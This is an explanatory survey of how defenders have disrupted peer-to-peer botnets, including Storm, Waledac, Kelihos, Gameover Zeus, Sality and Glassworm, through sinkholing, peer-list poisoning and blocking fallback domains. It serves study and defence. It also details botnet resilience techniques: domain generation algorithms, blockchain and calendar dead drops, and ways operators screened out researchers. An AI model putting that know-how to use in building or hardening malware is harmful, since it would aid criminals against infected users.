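A sinkhole is a machine run by defenders that bots connect to instead of the operator's network. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the attack succeeds when every bot's peer list contains at least one sinkhole and no other reachable bot. Defenders must first get the sinkholes onto the lists, then remove the real peers, and finally keep the bots from reaching the operator any other way. Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of such attacks and tested them on the live botnets, but did not attempt a full takedown.

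Kelihos was the easiest target. Its bots preferred the most recently active peers and accepted peer lists they had not asked for, so a single message could replace a bot's whole list. Researchers had already sinkholed the first two versions, and Rossow and colleagues expected the attack to work on the third because it used essentially the same protocol. Threatpost reports in *Peer-to-Peer Botnets Resilient to Takedown Attempts* that one of Rossow's colleagues, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, took down a version of Kelihos live at a security conference in 2013. Kelihos had a fallback web domain that led to other infected machines, but bots used it only when none of their peers responded, so sinkholes that kept responding would not trigger it.

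ZeroAccess bots kept the 256 peers with the latest timestamps, so the prototype sent them invalid addresses with very recent timestamps, which could overwrite a bot's entire list. Real bots announced themselves so often that a sinkhole's address disappeared within seconds unless the defenders kept sending it. Bots behind routers could not receive these messages, but they could pick up the sinkhole's address from bots that did. Their routers then blocked the real bots' announcements that would have replaced the false entry. Rossow and colleagues expected the attack to disrupt the whole network over time, but they did not take it that far.

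Gameover Zeus was harder to disrupt. The researchers got sinkholes onto peer lists by sending requests, then crawled the network for links and redirected them with messages that carried other bots' identifiers. They poisoned the hidden bots through replies to their requests for peers. The blacklist and the limit of ten entries per reply slowed the researchers down. A bot that had received no update for seven days also tried a set of fixed addresses. If those failed, it used a domain generation algorithm, which computed 1,000 web domains a week where the bot could look for a new peer list. The list had to carry the operator's signature, so defenders could not supply a fake one. As long as these fallbacks worked, an attack on the peer lists would have only a temporary effect.

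In Sality, the researchers' high-scoring sinkholes spread to many hidden bots, but the real peers also had high scores and stayed on the lists. The researchers could disable a known super peer's entry by forging an announcement from it with a different port. The receiving bot then changed the port on its list and could no longer contact that peer. This worked only on bots that accept incoming messages, and most Sality bots don't. Rossow and colleagues found no other way to damage the entries of well-established peers and called Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

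### Splitting a botnet into pieces

Partitioning means deleting all the arrows between two groups of bots or, in the extreme case, isolating every bot. It needs no sinkhole, so the operator has no obvious machine to attack in return. But it is almost impossible to undo, and defenders lose their access to the bots. A sinkhole, by contrast, records which machines are infected, which helps internet providers warn the owners. Rossow and colleagues therefore regard partitioning as a last resort, and they tried it on only one bot at a time.

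They isolated a bot in every botnet they tested. Bots behind routers could stay isolated for good unless a fallback restored contact, because no other bot could reach them. Bots that accepted incoming connections recovered quickly, since others still had their addresses and soon sent them new peers. So a partial attack on the super peers would probably wear off, and defenders would have to keep deleting links until they had isolated the whole network. The study did not test whether that was feasible.

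Rossow and colleagues conclude that "all real-world P2P botnets are susceptible to at least one" of the strategies in their model. The finding dates from 2012 and depends on flaws in particular versions of the malware that an operator could fix. Researchers had already published designs for more resistant botnets, but Rossow and colleagues knew of no criminals using them. The finding is also weaker than it sounds because a botnet counts as susceptible even if the attack works only for a week, as with Gameover Zeus, or only on part of the network, as with Sality.

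A botnet's age doesn't indicate how strong it is either. ZeroAccess, active since 2009, was one of the longest-lived families in the study, yet Rossow and colleagues considered it relatively simple to sinkhole.

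## Isolating bots by corrupting their peer lists

Rossow and colleagues stopped at prototypes, but other researchers have used peer-list poisoning to take whole botnets away from their operators. They first take apart a copy of the malware to learn its rules. As with a sensor, they then run reachable machines that follow those rules, and bots add these machines to their peer lists. Next, the researchers replace the real bots on those lists with more of their own machines, called sinkholes. They can do this directly only to bots that accept incoming connections. A bot behind a home router must make contact first, so the researchers wait for its next regular check and put the false addresses in their reply.

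Suppose a hidden bot has ten peers on its list and one of them is a sinkhole. When the bot next checks in, the sinkhole can send it ten more sinkhole addresses. If the malware prefers newer entries, the bot drops its nine real peers and then contacts only the defenders. But if even one real peer stays on the list, it can still pass on the operator's orders and the addresses of more real bots. Removing the real entries is therefore usually harder than adding false ones.

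### Storm's search keys

Storm's bots found their control nodes by searching for the day's keys in Overnet, so defenders could attack the entries under those keys instead of the peer lists. Holz and colleagues tried this in the winter of 2007 to 2008, after measuring the botnet's size.

Their crawler covered the whole network in 20 to 40 seconds. It found between 45,000 and 80,000 members of Overnet online at a time, but many of these were ordinary file-sharers. To pick out the bots, the researchers added about 16.8 million (2<sup>24</sup>) false members, all run from a single computer. When a search reached one of them, it replied with the addresses of other false members closer to the key, until the searcher sent its request to the researchers. They saw 5,000 to 6,000 machines a day publish Storm's distinctive entries. That is a minimum, because only bots with public addresses published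 anything. On Stormnet, where every member was a bot, the crawler counted between 5,000 and 40,000 online at a time.

The researchers then tried to hide one of Storm's keys by placing false members closer to it than any real member, hoping that every search would end at the false ones. This had worked in another file-sharing network, but Overnet and Stormnet spread copies of each entry widely, so searchers could still find some.

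Flooding the key with junk worked better. About every five seconds, the researchers tried to publish fake entries on about 2,200 members whose identifiers began with the same four bits as the key, and about 400 accepted them. A search for the key then returned so many results that it stopped before reaching the real entries stored further from the key. In searches run from a second computer on a different network, Storm's entries almost vanished within minutes and came back when the flooding stopped.

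The real entries were still in the network, and the researchers found them with a search program that asked every member. The attack therefore relied on Storm's bots searching in the standard way, which the operator could have changed in an update. Holz and colleagues conclude that polluting all of Storm's keys would disrupt the botnet, but they show results for only one key. To keep the botnet disrupted, a defender would have had to flood 32 keys a day for each version of the malware, or about 1,000 a day for all the versions in use.

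Other groups were attacking Storm at the same time, and a joke at one security conference described the network shrinking to a handful of real bots with an army of researchers fighting over them. In *Storm*, Enright, Voelker and colleagues describe how their crawler kept crashing on false data that others had put into the network. They could recognize real bots because a flaw in Storm's random number generator gave the bots' identifiers a pattern. Among the impostors, they found machines that invented peers, sent searches round in circles, flooded keys with junk or knocked out anyone who searched for certain content. (They call the junk flooding an "Eclipse attack", Holz and colleagues' name for the method that failed.)

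Storm's makers noticed the attention and changed the design more than once. In the May 2008 version that Enright and colleagues describe, disrupting the searches could stop a bot from finding a new proxy, but it did not affect the servers that sent commands.

### How Storm ended

None of these experiments was shown to have destroyed Storm. Enright told a conference on 20 October 2007 that the network was already shrinking quickly, according to Campus Technology's *Storm Botnet Ebbing, Says UC San Diego Analyst* (2007). Microsoft had added Storm to its free malware removal tool the month before, and the tool cleaned 274,372 infected machines in the first week. Microsoft's *Storm Drain* estimates that about 100,000 of them had been active in a botnet of almost half a million. The operators immediately released a new version of the malware, and Microsoft expected the botnet to recover slowly.

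By the end of 2007, Microsoft's count had reached 526,000 machines, and one of its security architects claimed the operators had given up. Keizer (2008), in *Microsoft didn't crush Storm, counter researchers*, reports that two researchers at rival Trend Micro disagreed. Their figures showed that the number of bots had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent, and Storm was still recruiting in the spring of 2008. They thought the gang had deliberately let Storm shrink and moved into other botnets to attract less attention.

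Storm sent its last spam on 18 September 2008. Damballa, a security company, estimated that it had about 47,000 bots left in October, down from close to half a million in early January, according to Dark Reading's *Storm may finally be over* (2008). (The January figure is far above the number that Holz and colleagues saw online in the same weeks. Damballa may have included infected machines that were switched off.)

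Atrivo, a Californian internet provider that hosted three of Storm's four control servers, lost its last internet connection three days after Storm's last spam. Granneman's *The end of Storm* reproduces a Washington Post report that credits the shutdown with hastening Storm's end. This is doubtful because the spam had already stopped, though four other providers had dropped Atrivo in the preceding weeks, which may already have disrupted its service. Joe Stewart of SecureWorks, who had studied Storm closely, told the newspaper that nobody could tell whether the shutdown had stopped the botnet or its owners had moved on.

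Stewart also thought somebody might have worked out the cryptographic key that Storm's controllers used to identify themselves to bots. Enright and colleagues describe a message, encrypted with such a key, that turned a reachable bot into a proxy. This key was separate from the weak password check between bots and control nodes. But Stewart (2009) later said that researchers had found ways to disrupt Storm but could never take over all of it at once. He gives more weight to Microsoft's tool, and says the owners apparently abandoned what was left.

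In December 2008, four German researchers promised a live demonstration of how to take over the Storm botnet in their talk *Stormfucker* (Wicherski, Werner and colleagues, 2008), but Storm had sent no spam for three months. According to Virus Bulletin, a method for disinfecting the remaining bots remotely had worked on sealed laboratory networks, but using it outside them might have been illegal.

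### Waledac's operator fights back

Waledac was already spreading when the four researchers gave their talk. Stewart considered it a complete rewrite of Storm that kept many of its techniques. *If only botmasters used Google Scholar* (Stock, 2011) describes how researchers poisoned Waledac's peer lists while the operator was trying to keep them out.

Each Waledac bot stored 500 addresses. To update its list, it sent 100 of them to a reachable bot, which merged them with its own list and sent addresses back. Researchers at the University of Mannheim wrote an imitation bot that added ten of its own addresses to each exchange, few enough to avoid attention. Real bots then spread these addresses. The researchers could contact only about one bot for every 17 hidden behind routers, so they needed the hidden bots to contact them.

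Eventually the operator noticed how many addresses belonged to one university and changed the malware so that reachable bots replied with an empty peer list. But Waledac also had a fallback web page that listed the last 100 reachable bots to report in, and the researchers had their machines report in too.

The operator started testing machines before he listed them. At first he asked each for a file named "readme.exe" and checked that it began with "MZ", the two letters at the start of any Windows program, so the researchers' machines sent back those two letters. He switched to files with random names and contents, which a real bot would fetch from his servers. The researchers recognized the address his tests came from and forwarded only those requests to his servers. He then sent the tests through other bots to hide their source, but the researchers still passed because they noticed that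 his tests used a numerical address, while an ordinary victim's request named one of the gang's web domains.

The researchers watched Waledac for months and counted between 50,000 and 130,000 bots. In mid-February 2010 they made sure their machines were listed on the fallback page, and on 22 February they began answering each request with 1,000 false peer entries. A crawler poisoned the peer lists of any new reachable bots it found. The fallback page went offline at the same time, and a court order disabled the domains that Waledac used to infect new victims. A hidden bot had no real peers left after a single contact with one of the researchers' machines.

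Microsoft had organized the legal side. Three days into the operation, Microsoft's Tim Cranton wrote that the vast majority of the bots had lost their connections to the operator, but that all were still infected. Stock's title refers to the several publications that had described the attack before it took place, one more than half a year earlier. The operator could have found these publications with an online search.

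### Kelihos returns three times

Kelihos appeared in late 2010, within a year of the Waledac operation. Like Waledac, it was tiered, and its bots accepted peer lists they had not requested.

In September 2011, Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over the first version of Kelihos, which had an estimated 40,000 bots. A replacement was soon running, and *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes its protocol as only slightly modified. On 21 March 2012, Stone-Gross's team at Dell SecureWorks worked with Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, to poison the new bots' peer lists with false entries. Each bot stored up to 250 peers, and the lists overlapped so much that almost the whole botnet formed a single cluster. The false entries spread through the links that normally carried the operator's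 orders, until they had replaced every real peer.

More than 118,000 bots contacted the sinkhole, nearly three times the estimate for the version taken down six months earlier. On average, about 14,000 were online at any one time. The gang didn't need to win back the computers it had lost, because it could pay other criminals to install the new malware. Stone-Gross found that the malware was spreading through these pay-per-install schemes, which often put other malware on the same machines.

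The takeover on stage in 2013 didn't end Kelihos either. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* says a fifth generation appeared that summer and estimates its size at 50,000 to 75,000 machines. According to CrowdStrike, the gang made the botnet more robust each time they rebuilt it. The fifth generation lasted nearly four years, much longer than earlier versions. But it was also taken down by peer-list poisoning, so the gang's improvements had not fixed that weakness.

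### The arrest in 2017

The April 2017 operation against Kelihos began with the arrest of Pyotr Levashov. CrowdStrike and the Justice Department both name him as the man behind Storm, Waledac and Kelihos. CrowdStrike then helped law enforcement spread a peer list that allowed the bots to contact only a sinkhole. Within days, the company had recorded 50,541 infected machines at the sinkhole.

The earlier history suggests why the arrest mattered. Waledac appeared about three months after Storm fell silent, and Kelihos followed Waledac within a year. Each takeover of Kelihos took away the gang's bots but left it with its customers, programmers and the money to buy new infections. If Levashov was in charge throughout, his arrest removed the person who had been rebuilding the operation each time.

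An arrest alone would have left tens of thousands of bots still able to receive commands. Levashov rented Kelihos to other criminals, who used it to distribute ransomware and banking malware, and an associate with access to the servers might have kept the business going if the peer lists had not been poisoned. Because the arrest and the poisoning happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed. CrowdStrike published its account in the week of the arrest, too early to know whether anyone would build a successor, so the main evidence that the arrest mattered is how quickly Levashov's botnets had come back while he was free.

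### Sality, 31 August 2026

CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called the Sality operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. CrowdStrike worked with the US Justice Department, the FBI, police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected computers. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Europol traces police work on the case back to 2017.

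The defenders faced two Sality botnets, versions 3 and 4. These had the same operator and shared much of their code, but they used incompatible messages and different signing keys, so bots in one could not communicate with bots in the other. The defenders could easily join either network because neither authenticated its peers. The operator also could not update the malware in files it had already infected, so he could not do as Waledac's operator had and add a new test each time researchers passed the last one.

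The real super peers were the main obstacle, because their high scores kept them on the lists. Rossow and colleagues had managed to disable such entries only by forging a port change, which did not work on most bots. CrowdStrike says it could invalidate the entries by manipulating the exchange in which a bot checks its peers. It does not publish the messages it used, so outsiders can't tell whether it forged a port change too or used a new method.

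CrowdStrike started with the super peers, because the other bots depended on them for orders. It replaced the real peers in their lists with sinkholes. Most of the remaining bots were behind routers, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact. A bot that already had a sinkhole's address would contact it at its next check, which happened every 40 minutes while the computer was on. The sinkhole then cleared the bot's list of real peers. An infected computer that had been off for months would go through the same process once it was switched on, if it had a sinkhole's address or could get one from another bot.

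Poisoning the peer lists stopped new orders, but bots still had the last list of download addresses that the operator had signed. The operator could have put new programs at those addresses without sending an order, so the police took down the addresses at the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, American agencies seized domains in the United States while the three European countries acted against other domains.

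The operation affected more than 15,000 infected machines. Some news reports gave much larger figures, such as the 11 million devices in Kapko's article. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* explains that that figure counts the internet addresses linked to Sality over its whole history, and one computer can use many addresses over the years.

### Malware left in place

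The defenders isolated these machines but did not clean them. CrowdStrike warns that programs Sality had already installed are still active. The one that replaces copied cryptocurrency wallet addresses presumably needs no further orders, so victims could still send money to the operator. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to warn the owners.

Sality can presumably still infect files. Copies made since the operation contain the poisoned peer list and should lead new victims to a sinkhole. Older infected files still contain the addresses of real super peers, which is one reason the defenders have to keep their sinkholes running.

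CrowdStrike says the operator has lost contact with all the infected machines. This is easier to believe of the hidden bots than of the super peers. The hidden bots can receive only replies, and they now contact only sinkholes. A super peer accepts messages from anyone and would still obey orders signed by the operator. If he kept a record of the super peers' addresses, he could try to contact them directly and reconnect them to each other. He would probably recover only a small part of the botnet, and the defenders could poison the peer lists again, but they would have to keep monitoring the botnet.

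He is in a position to try, since the authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly identified him, though CrowdStrike believes the group behind Sality works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. According to Kapko, the company considers the botnet beyond recovery. The Record was less certain that week, saying the operator might rebuild it or set up something else. After Kelihos, the second possibility deserves more attention. He can no longer update Sality, but he can still write new malware.

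### Whether peer-to-peer botnets are "not invincible"

CrowdStrike concludes that the operation shows peer-to-peer design is "not invincible". The company is describing its own work in a post that also advertises its products, and its claim that every infected machine now reports to its sinkholes rests on its own measurements. The Justice Department confirms the operation but gives no figures for how many bots lost contact.

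Even so, the claim is modest, and it had already proved true of Waledac and Kelihos. It is harder to say how much the design protected Sality. The malware was 23 years old in 2026 and had used a peer-to-peer network for about 18 years, during which its protocol barely changed. CrowdStrike could therefore use weaknesses that had probably existed for most of the botnet's life. Sality may have lasted so long partly because few people tried to stop it. CrowdStrike can document at least $150,000 in theft over eight years, which is small for an international police case. Kelihos, which distributed ransomware and sent spam in bulk, was taken over four times in six years.

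The technical work was also considerable, and defenders can reuse only part of it. The general plan was the same for Waledac, Kelihos and Sality, but the tricks that removed real peers from the first two would not have worked against Sality's peer scoring. For each new protocol, defenders have to reverse-engineer the malware again and find another flaw, and there may not be one as useful.

CrowdStrike had an advantage with Sality, which had no built-in fallback. Sality bots without a real peer could not look for the operator anywhere else, whereas Gameover Zeus bots could do so through their domain generation algorithm.

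## Cutting every fallback channel at once

A second channel protects a botnet even if the bots rarely use it, because the operator can use it to repair the first. Suppose a botnet has a peer-to-peer network and one backup web domain. On Monday, defenders poison the peer lists. The bots can't reach each other, so they turn to the domain, where the operator posts a list of real peers on Tuesday. By Wednesday the bots are passing on orders again, perhaps with a new version of the malware that lacks the flaw the defenders used, so blocking the domain on Thursday is too late. Blocking the domain first would have been no better, because the operator could have told the bots about a new one through the peer network.

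Defenders therefore have to block both channels before the operator can react. With Gameover Zeus they had less than a day. Peterson (2014), who led the FBI's investigation from Pittsburgh, told a federal court in *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* that the gang could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours. The gang had done so many times after researchers attacked the botnet or published its weaknesses.

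The gang had also used its backup domains to repair the botnet. Krebs on Security (2014) interviewed two anonymous experts who helped plan and carry out that year's operation against it. One recalled that a faulty version of the malware could not receive updates through the peer network, so the gang registered a few of the backup domains and relied on them alone for a while.

### Why the first attacks failed

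Researchers had already tried to take over Gameover Zeus. CERT Polska's *ZeuS-P2P internals* (2013), a technical study of the malware, covers attacks on the peer network in the spring and autumn of 2012.

One of the experts told Krebs on Security that the researchers behind the first attack did not know about the botnet's proxy layer, the bots that relayed stolen data to the gang. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) explains that the gang also sent commands through these proxies and each bot kept a list of up to 20 proxies. A bot with a poisoned peer list no longer got its daily settings and weekly software updates from its neighbours, but it could still contact the gang through a proxy.

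According to Peterson, the botnet had thousands of proxy nodes. The gang seems to have chosen them by location, how long they had belonged to the botnet and how often they were online. More proxies stood between these nodes and the gang's own servers, so an investigator who found a proxy node still had not found the servers.

After each attack, the gang studied what the researchers had done and strengthened the botnet. But the same expert said the gang sometimes overreacted and added features that defenders could later use against it. He did not identify these features, and the technical plan is redacted in the published version of Peterson's declaration, so the exact flaws remain secret.

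### A thousand domains a week

The domain generation algorithm in Gameover Zeus worked much like Storm's search keys, in that the bots and the operator could each calculate the same list. It produced 1,000 domains a week, each a name like "acawktkhtdfqfumnttoaydwckn" followed by .com, .net, .org, .biz, .info or .ru.

At least once a week, each bot picked a random place in the list and tried one domain after another until it got an answer. It then requested a peer list and added some of the addresses to its own list. Peterson notes that a bot also did this whenever it had fewer than 25 peers. An attack that removed most of a bot's peers would therefore send it to the backup domains.

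The operator needed to register only one domain. If nobody had registered the other 999, a bot would have reached it after about 500 attempts on average. If defenders had blocked 990 and he had registered the remaining ten, a bot would have needed about 90 attempts to reach one of them.

Defenders can do better by redirecting the domains to their own server, because a bot stops searching at the first domain that answers. If they missed one domain and redirected the other 999, only about one bot in 1,000 would find the missed one each week. Those bots could still give the addresses of real peers to other bots.

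Researchers had extracted the algorithm from the malware, so they could also calculate the lists for future weeks. The gang could change the algorithm only by sending the bots an update, which it could not do once it had lost contact with them.

American registries, which manage web domains, controlled five of the six endings. Sandee and colleagues say that some registries cooperated voluntarily and others required a court order. The sixth, .ru, belongs to Russia. If all six were equally common, about 167 of each week's domains ended in .ru. The gang could have recovered up to a sixth of the bots every week by registering all of those.

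An American court could order the largest American internet providers to block the .ru domains, but only about a quarter of the infected computers were in the United States. One expert told Krebs on Security that .ru was "always a challenge" and that personal contacts had helped. The US government also asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, to arrange for the .ru domains to be blocked. Once that was done, the internet providers no longer had to block them.

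The blocking had to continue for as long as infected computers kept looking for the domains. The *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2015) ordered registries to redirect another list of Gameover Zeus domains by 31 August 2015, 15 months after the operation. At 1,000 domains a week, each additional year of blocking meant another 52,000.

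Sandee and colleagues say the defenders also used the redirected domains to give bots a special peer list. It is unclear how this worked, since Rossow and colleagues had found that bots accepted a list from these domains only if the gang had signed it. But even if the bots rejected the list, redirecting the domains kept the gang from using them.

### Operation Tovar

Police and companies attacked the Gameover Zeus botnet in Operation Tovar. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’* reports that the FBI's Pittsburgh office came across the botnet in June 2012 while investigating a theft from a small business. By the end of that year, the investigators had decided to go after the botnet as well as the gang behind it. They then spent more than a year preparing.

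*Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks* (Caldwell, 2014) describes the final month of the operation. On 7 May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. On 19 May, prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev. On 28 May, a judge issued civil orders allowing the government to redirect the bots to a substitute server. The government had asked him to hear the case without notifying the gang. Peterson warned that, with advance notice, the gang could quickly move its servers or change how its machines communicated.

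The attack began on Friday 30 May. The defenders had to deal with three channels:

- **The peer network.** The defenders replaced real peers with sinkholes. Peterson told Motherboard that the team needed to control fewer than ten machines in the botnet to do this. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike said the aim was to "turn the distributed peer-to-peer network back into a centralized one".
- **The proxies.** The defenders also poisoned the bots' proxy lists. But a bot switched to a new proxy only if its current one, or the server behind it, stopped responding. Internet providers therefore gave the investigators control over the gang's proxies.
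- **The backup domains.** Registries redirected these to the defenders' server.

At the same time, police seized servers in Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that taking these systems offline was meant to stop the gang from regaining control of the botnet in the first few hours.

Accounts differ on whether the gang resisted. Peterson told Motherboard that Bogachev noticed the attack within an hour and fought the team online for four or five hours. Caldwell also mentions countermeasures over the weekend. But an expert interviewed by Krebs on Security said he was surprised that the gang did not fight back. Peterson was in charge and gives the most detail, so his account is probably more accurate, though the expert may have been watching a different part of the operation. Either way, the gang did not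 regain control.

The operation needed help from many organizations. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* lists police forces from eleven countries besides the United States, and Europol's cybercrime centre. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike provided the main technical support, and more than a dozen other companies and groups helped, including Microsoft, Symantec and Shadowserver. Sandee and colleagues also credit Rossow and Andriesse, who had tested attacks on the live botnet in 2012.

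### The people behind the botnet

The FBI identified Bogachev from a server in the United Kingdom that British authorities had copied for it. The server held a ledger of hundreds of thefts and a website called Businessclub, where the gang tracked technical problems. Someone had repeatedly logged in as an administrator from internet addresses that also appeared in the records of Bogachev's personal account, and Peterson counted thousands of matches.

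Bogachev belonged to a gang that Sandee and colleagues describe as having two leaders, a support staff and more than 20 affiliates. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014) explains that the gang could divide the botnet into smaller ones, each run by a different person. But Peterson found that a few administrators had most of the power. Besides Bogachev, the government sued four people it knew only by their online names, because it believed they had enough control to obey an order to stop.

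The Pittsburgh indictment charged Bogachev with 14 counts, including computer hacking, bank fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors in Omaha filed a separate complaint about an earlier version of Zeus. Operation Tovar took the botnet from its operators, but Bogachev, whom the FBI considered a leader, was still at large when Motherboard spoke to Peterson in August 2015. The United States had offered a $3 million reward.

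### Infections before and after

The figures below include estimates from before the operation and figures the government gave the court afterward. The Associated Press (2014) and CRN's *DOJ* reported the court figures.

| Date | Computers | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | All infected computers | Peterson |
| 27 May 2014 | About 250,000 | Bots active at any one time | Peterson |
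| 2 June 2014 | More than 300,000 | Computers freed over the weekend | Caldwell |
| 3 June 2014 | 350,000 | Computers connected to the substitute server | Associated Press |
| 6 June 2014 | 200,407 | Computers still infected | CRN |
| 7 July 2014 | 137,863 | Computers still infected | CRN |
| August 2015 | About 30,000 | Computers still infected | Motherboard |

The fall from 350,000 to 200,407 in three days is probably not real. The first figure may include every computer that had contacted the server since the operation began, and the second only those that did so in a shorter period. The two CRN figures are easier to compare and show a 31 per cent drop in a month as owners and internet providers removed the malware.

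CrowdStrike reported more than two million quarantined machines and called that a lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with Peterson's maximum of one million. CrowdStrike tried to remove duplicates but warned that researchers' monitoring programs and earlier attacks had left a lot of false data in the network.

A better measure of the disruption is whether the gang could still reach the infected machines. In July, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* stated that "all or nearly all" active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. That was the government's assessment of its own operation, but no source reports that the gang regained control of the old botnet.

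### CryptoLocker

CryptoLocker was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. The gang installed it on many Gameover Zeus bots, and it also spread by email. By April 2014 it had infected more than 234,000 computers.

CryptoLocker was easier to stop because it had to contact a command server before it could encrypt anything. A newly infected computer first tried a domain written into the malware. If that failed, it calculated 1,000 more domains a day and tried those. CryptoLocker had no peer network, so the plan was to seize its main servers, in Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and block the domains. Caldwell said CryptoLocker had stopped working by the Saturday of the operation.

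This protected people whose files were still intact, but it harmed some whose files CryptoLocker had already encrypted, because they could no longer pay for the key. Peterson expected this group to be small because the gang gave victims only 72 hours to pay, and most who intended to pay would do so within that time.

In July, SC Media reported that the security company Bitdefender had found CryptoLocker's infrastructure still running and thought a new version might appear. The Justice Department maintained that infected computers could not reach that infrastructure. Both could be true, since a server can stay online after the domains that lead to it stop working.

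### A new version without the peer network

On 10 July 2014, six weeks after the operation, spam emails began to spread a new version of Gameover Zeus. Dell SecureWorks (2014) found that its makers had removed the peer-to-peer network. The new bots looked for command servers only through a domain generation algorithm, which now produced 1,000 domains a day. The defenders still controlled the gang's old bots, so whoever ran the new version had to build a botnet by infecting computers again.

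Without the peer network, the botnet was much easier to observe. Dell SecureWorks took over one of the domains for 11 July, and 177 infected computers contacted it within twelve hours. The researchers could not give these computers orders, because the malware used encryption to check that it was communicating with its operator's servers.

Blocking the domains in advance was now a bigger job. *Gameover Zeus Variants Targeting Ukraine, US* (Cosovan, 2014) describes two separate botnets that used the new malware, one generating 1,000 domains a day and the other 10,000. Blocking the second botnet's domains for a year would have required a list of 3.65 million names, 70 times as many as for the original Gameover Zeus.

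It is uncertain who ran the new version. *Crooks Seek Revival of 'Gameover Zeus' Botnet* (Krebs, 2014) presented it as an attempt to revive the old botnet. Malcovery, the security company that identified it, thought the original criminals were refusing to give up, and some evidence supports this. Peterson had said that the gang did not share Gameover Zeus with outsiders, so whoever had the code probably got it from a member. The emails also came from Cutwail, the spam botnet that had spread the original.

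But Cutwail sent spam for other criminals too. Dell SecureWorks found that the new command servers were hidden behind a botnet that another group rented to many customers, whereas the old gang had paid for expensive servers of its own. The new version also ran as two botnets with different settings, which may have had different operators. A former affiliate could have taken the code, or the gang could have sold it. None of this evidence connects Bogachev himself to the new version.

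### Glassworm's dead drops

Glassworm, a botnet that has targeted software developers since at least early 2025, had four channels through which its operators could control it. They hid malware in code editor add-ons and packages of reusable code, and used stolen passwords to insert it into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A developer's computer is valuable to criminals because they can use it to tamper with programs that thousands of other people will install.

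According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), the bots could find their operators in four ways:

| Channel | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Solana, a public blockchain | Addresses of command servers, in the notes attached to transactions |
| BitTorrent's distributed hash table | Settings stored under public keys that were written into the malware |
| Google Calendar | Encoded paths to command servers, in the titles of events |
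| Rented servers | The malicious programs themselves |

The first three were dead drops, public services where an operator leaves data for bots to collect. The operators could rent a new server, post its address in a dead drop and wait for the bots to find it. BitTorrent's millions of ordinary users already maintained a peer-to-peer network, so the operators did not need their own.

CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver attacked all four channels at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. CrowdStrike says the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild quickly. It also says the bots can no longer receive orders and now all contact an address CrowdStrike runs.

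Google can presumably delete a calendar event, and a hosting company can switch off a server, but nobody can delete a Solana transaction. The record can still become useless, because it contains only an address. Bots that read it will find nothing if the server at that address goes offline, and will reach a sinkhole if the hosting company gives the address to defenders. The operators cannot correct an old record, so they have to add a new one.

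The operators can add a new record to the Solana blockchain in a few minutes. To prevent this, defenders would need the private key to the operators' Solana account, or a way to stop the bots from reading new records. They might persuade the companies that provide access to the blockchain to refuse requests for that account. If the malware allowed it, they could also use another channel to make the bots stop checking Solana.

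CrowdStrike does not explain what it did about the Solana records. If it only took over the servers listed in the latest records, the operators could undo its work with a new transaction. It is also unclear how CrowdStrike dealt with the BitTorrent entries. In Storm's network, researchers could bury the operator's entries under junk because bots did not check who had written them. Glassworm's use of public keys suggests that its bots did check, in which case junk entries would not have worked.

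The claim that the bots are out of reach comes from CrowdStrike itself. The company gives no count of infected machines and announced no arrests. It thinks the operators are probably in Russia. They had changed their methods repeatedly for more than a year.

### KadNap's hidden controllers

KadNap, a botnet that Lumen Technologies discovered in August 2025, consists mainly of infected Asus routers. LeMagIT's *Botnets : la lutte progresse, mais la menace persiste* (2026) puts its size at more than 14,000 devices, 60 per cent of them in the United States. Its operators sell access to the devices through a service called Doppelganger, which customers can use to guess passwords or attack chosen targets from other people's internet connections.

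KadNap hides the location of its control servers in its own version of Kademlia, a distributed hash table like the one Storm's bots searched for their control nodes nearly twenty years earlier. An investigator watching an infected router sees it exchange messages with many other machines, as file-sharing software does, and has to work out which of them are control servers.

Infecting routers also helps the operators, because a router normally has its own public address. KadNap may therefore have far fewer hidden bots than Sality or Gameover Zeus.

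Lumen identified some of the control servers and blocked traffic to them. Since Lumen runs a large part of the internet's long-distance network, this could cut off many bots at once. But the company can block only traffic that crosses its own network, and the operators can move to new servers and publish the new addresses through the hash table. LeMagIT still described the botnet as active in March 2026, after Lumen had started blocking it.

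## Emotet: seizing tiered servers and sending an uninstaller

Emotet's operators also hid their main servers, but behind other servers. Emotet was not a peer-to-peer botnet, and once police controlled its servers in January 2021, they could send the bots a program that shut the malware down, which defenders never managed to do with Gameover Zeus or Sality.

Researchers first found Emotet in 2014, when it stole bank details. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals. Victims received Word documents that looked like invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. If they opened one and allowed it to run macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, the macros installed Emotet. The operators' customers could then add their own malware, such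 as the banking malware TrickBot or the ransomware Ryuk.

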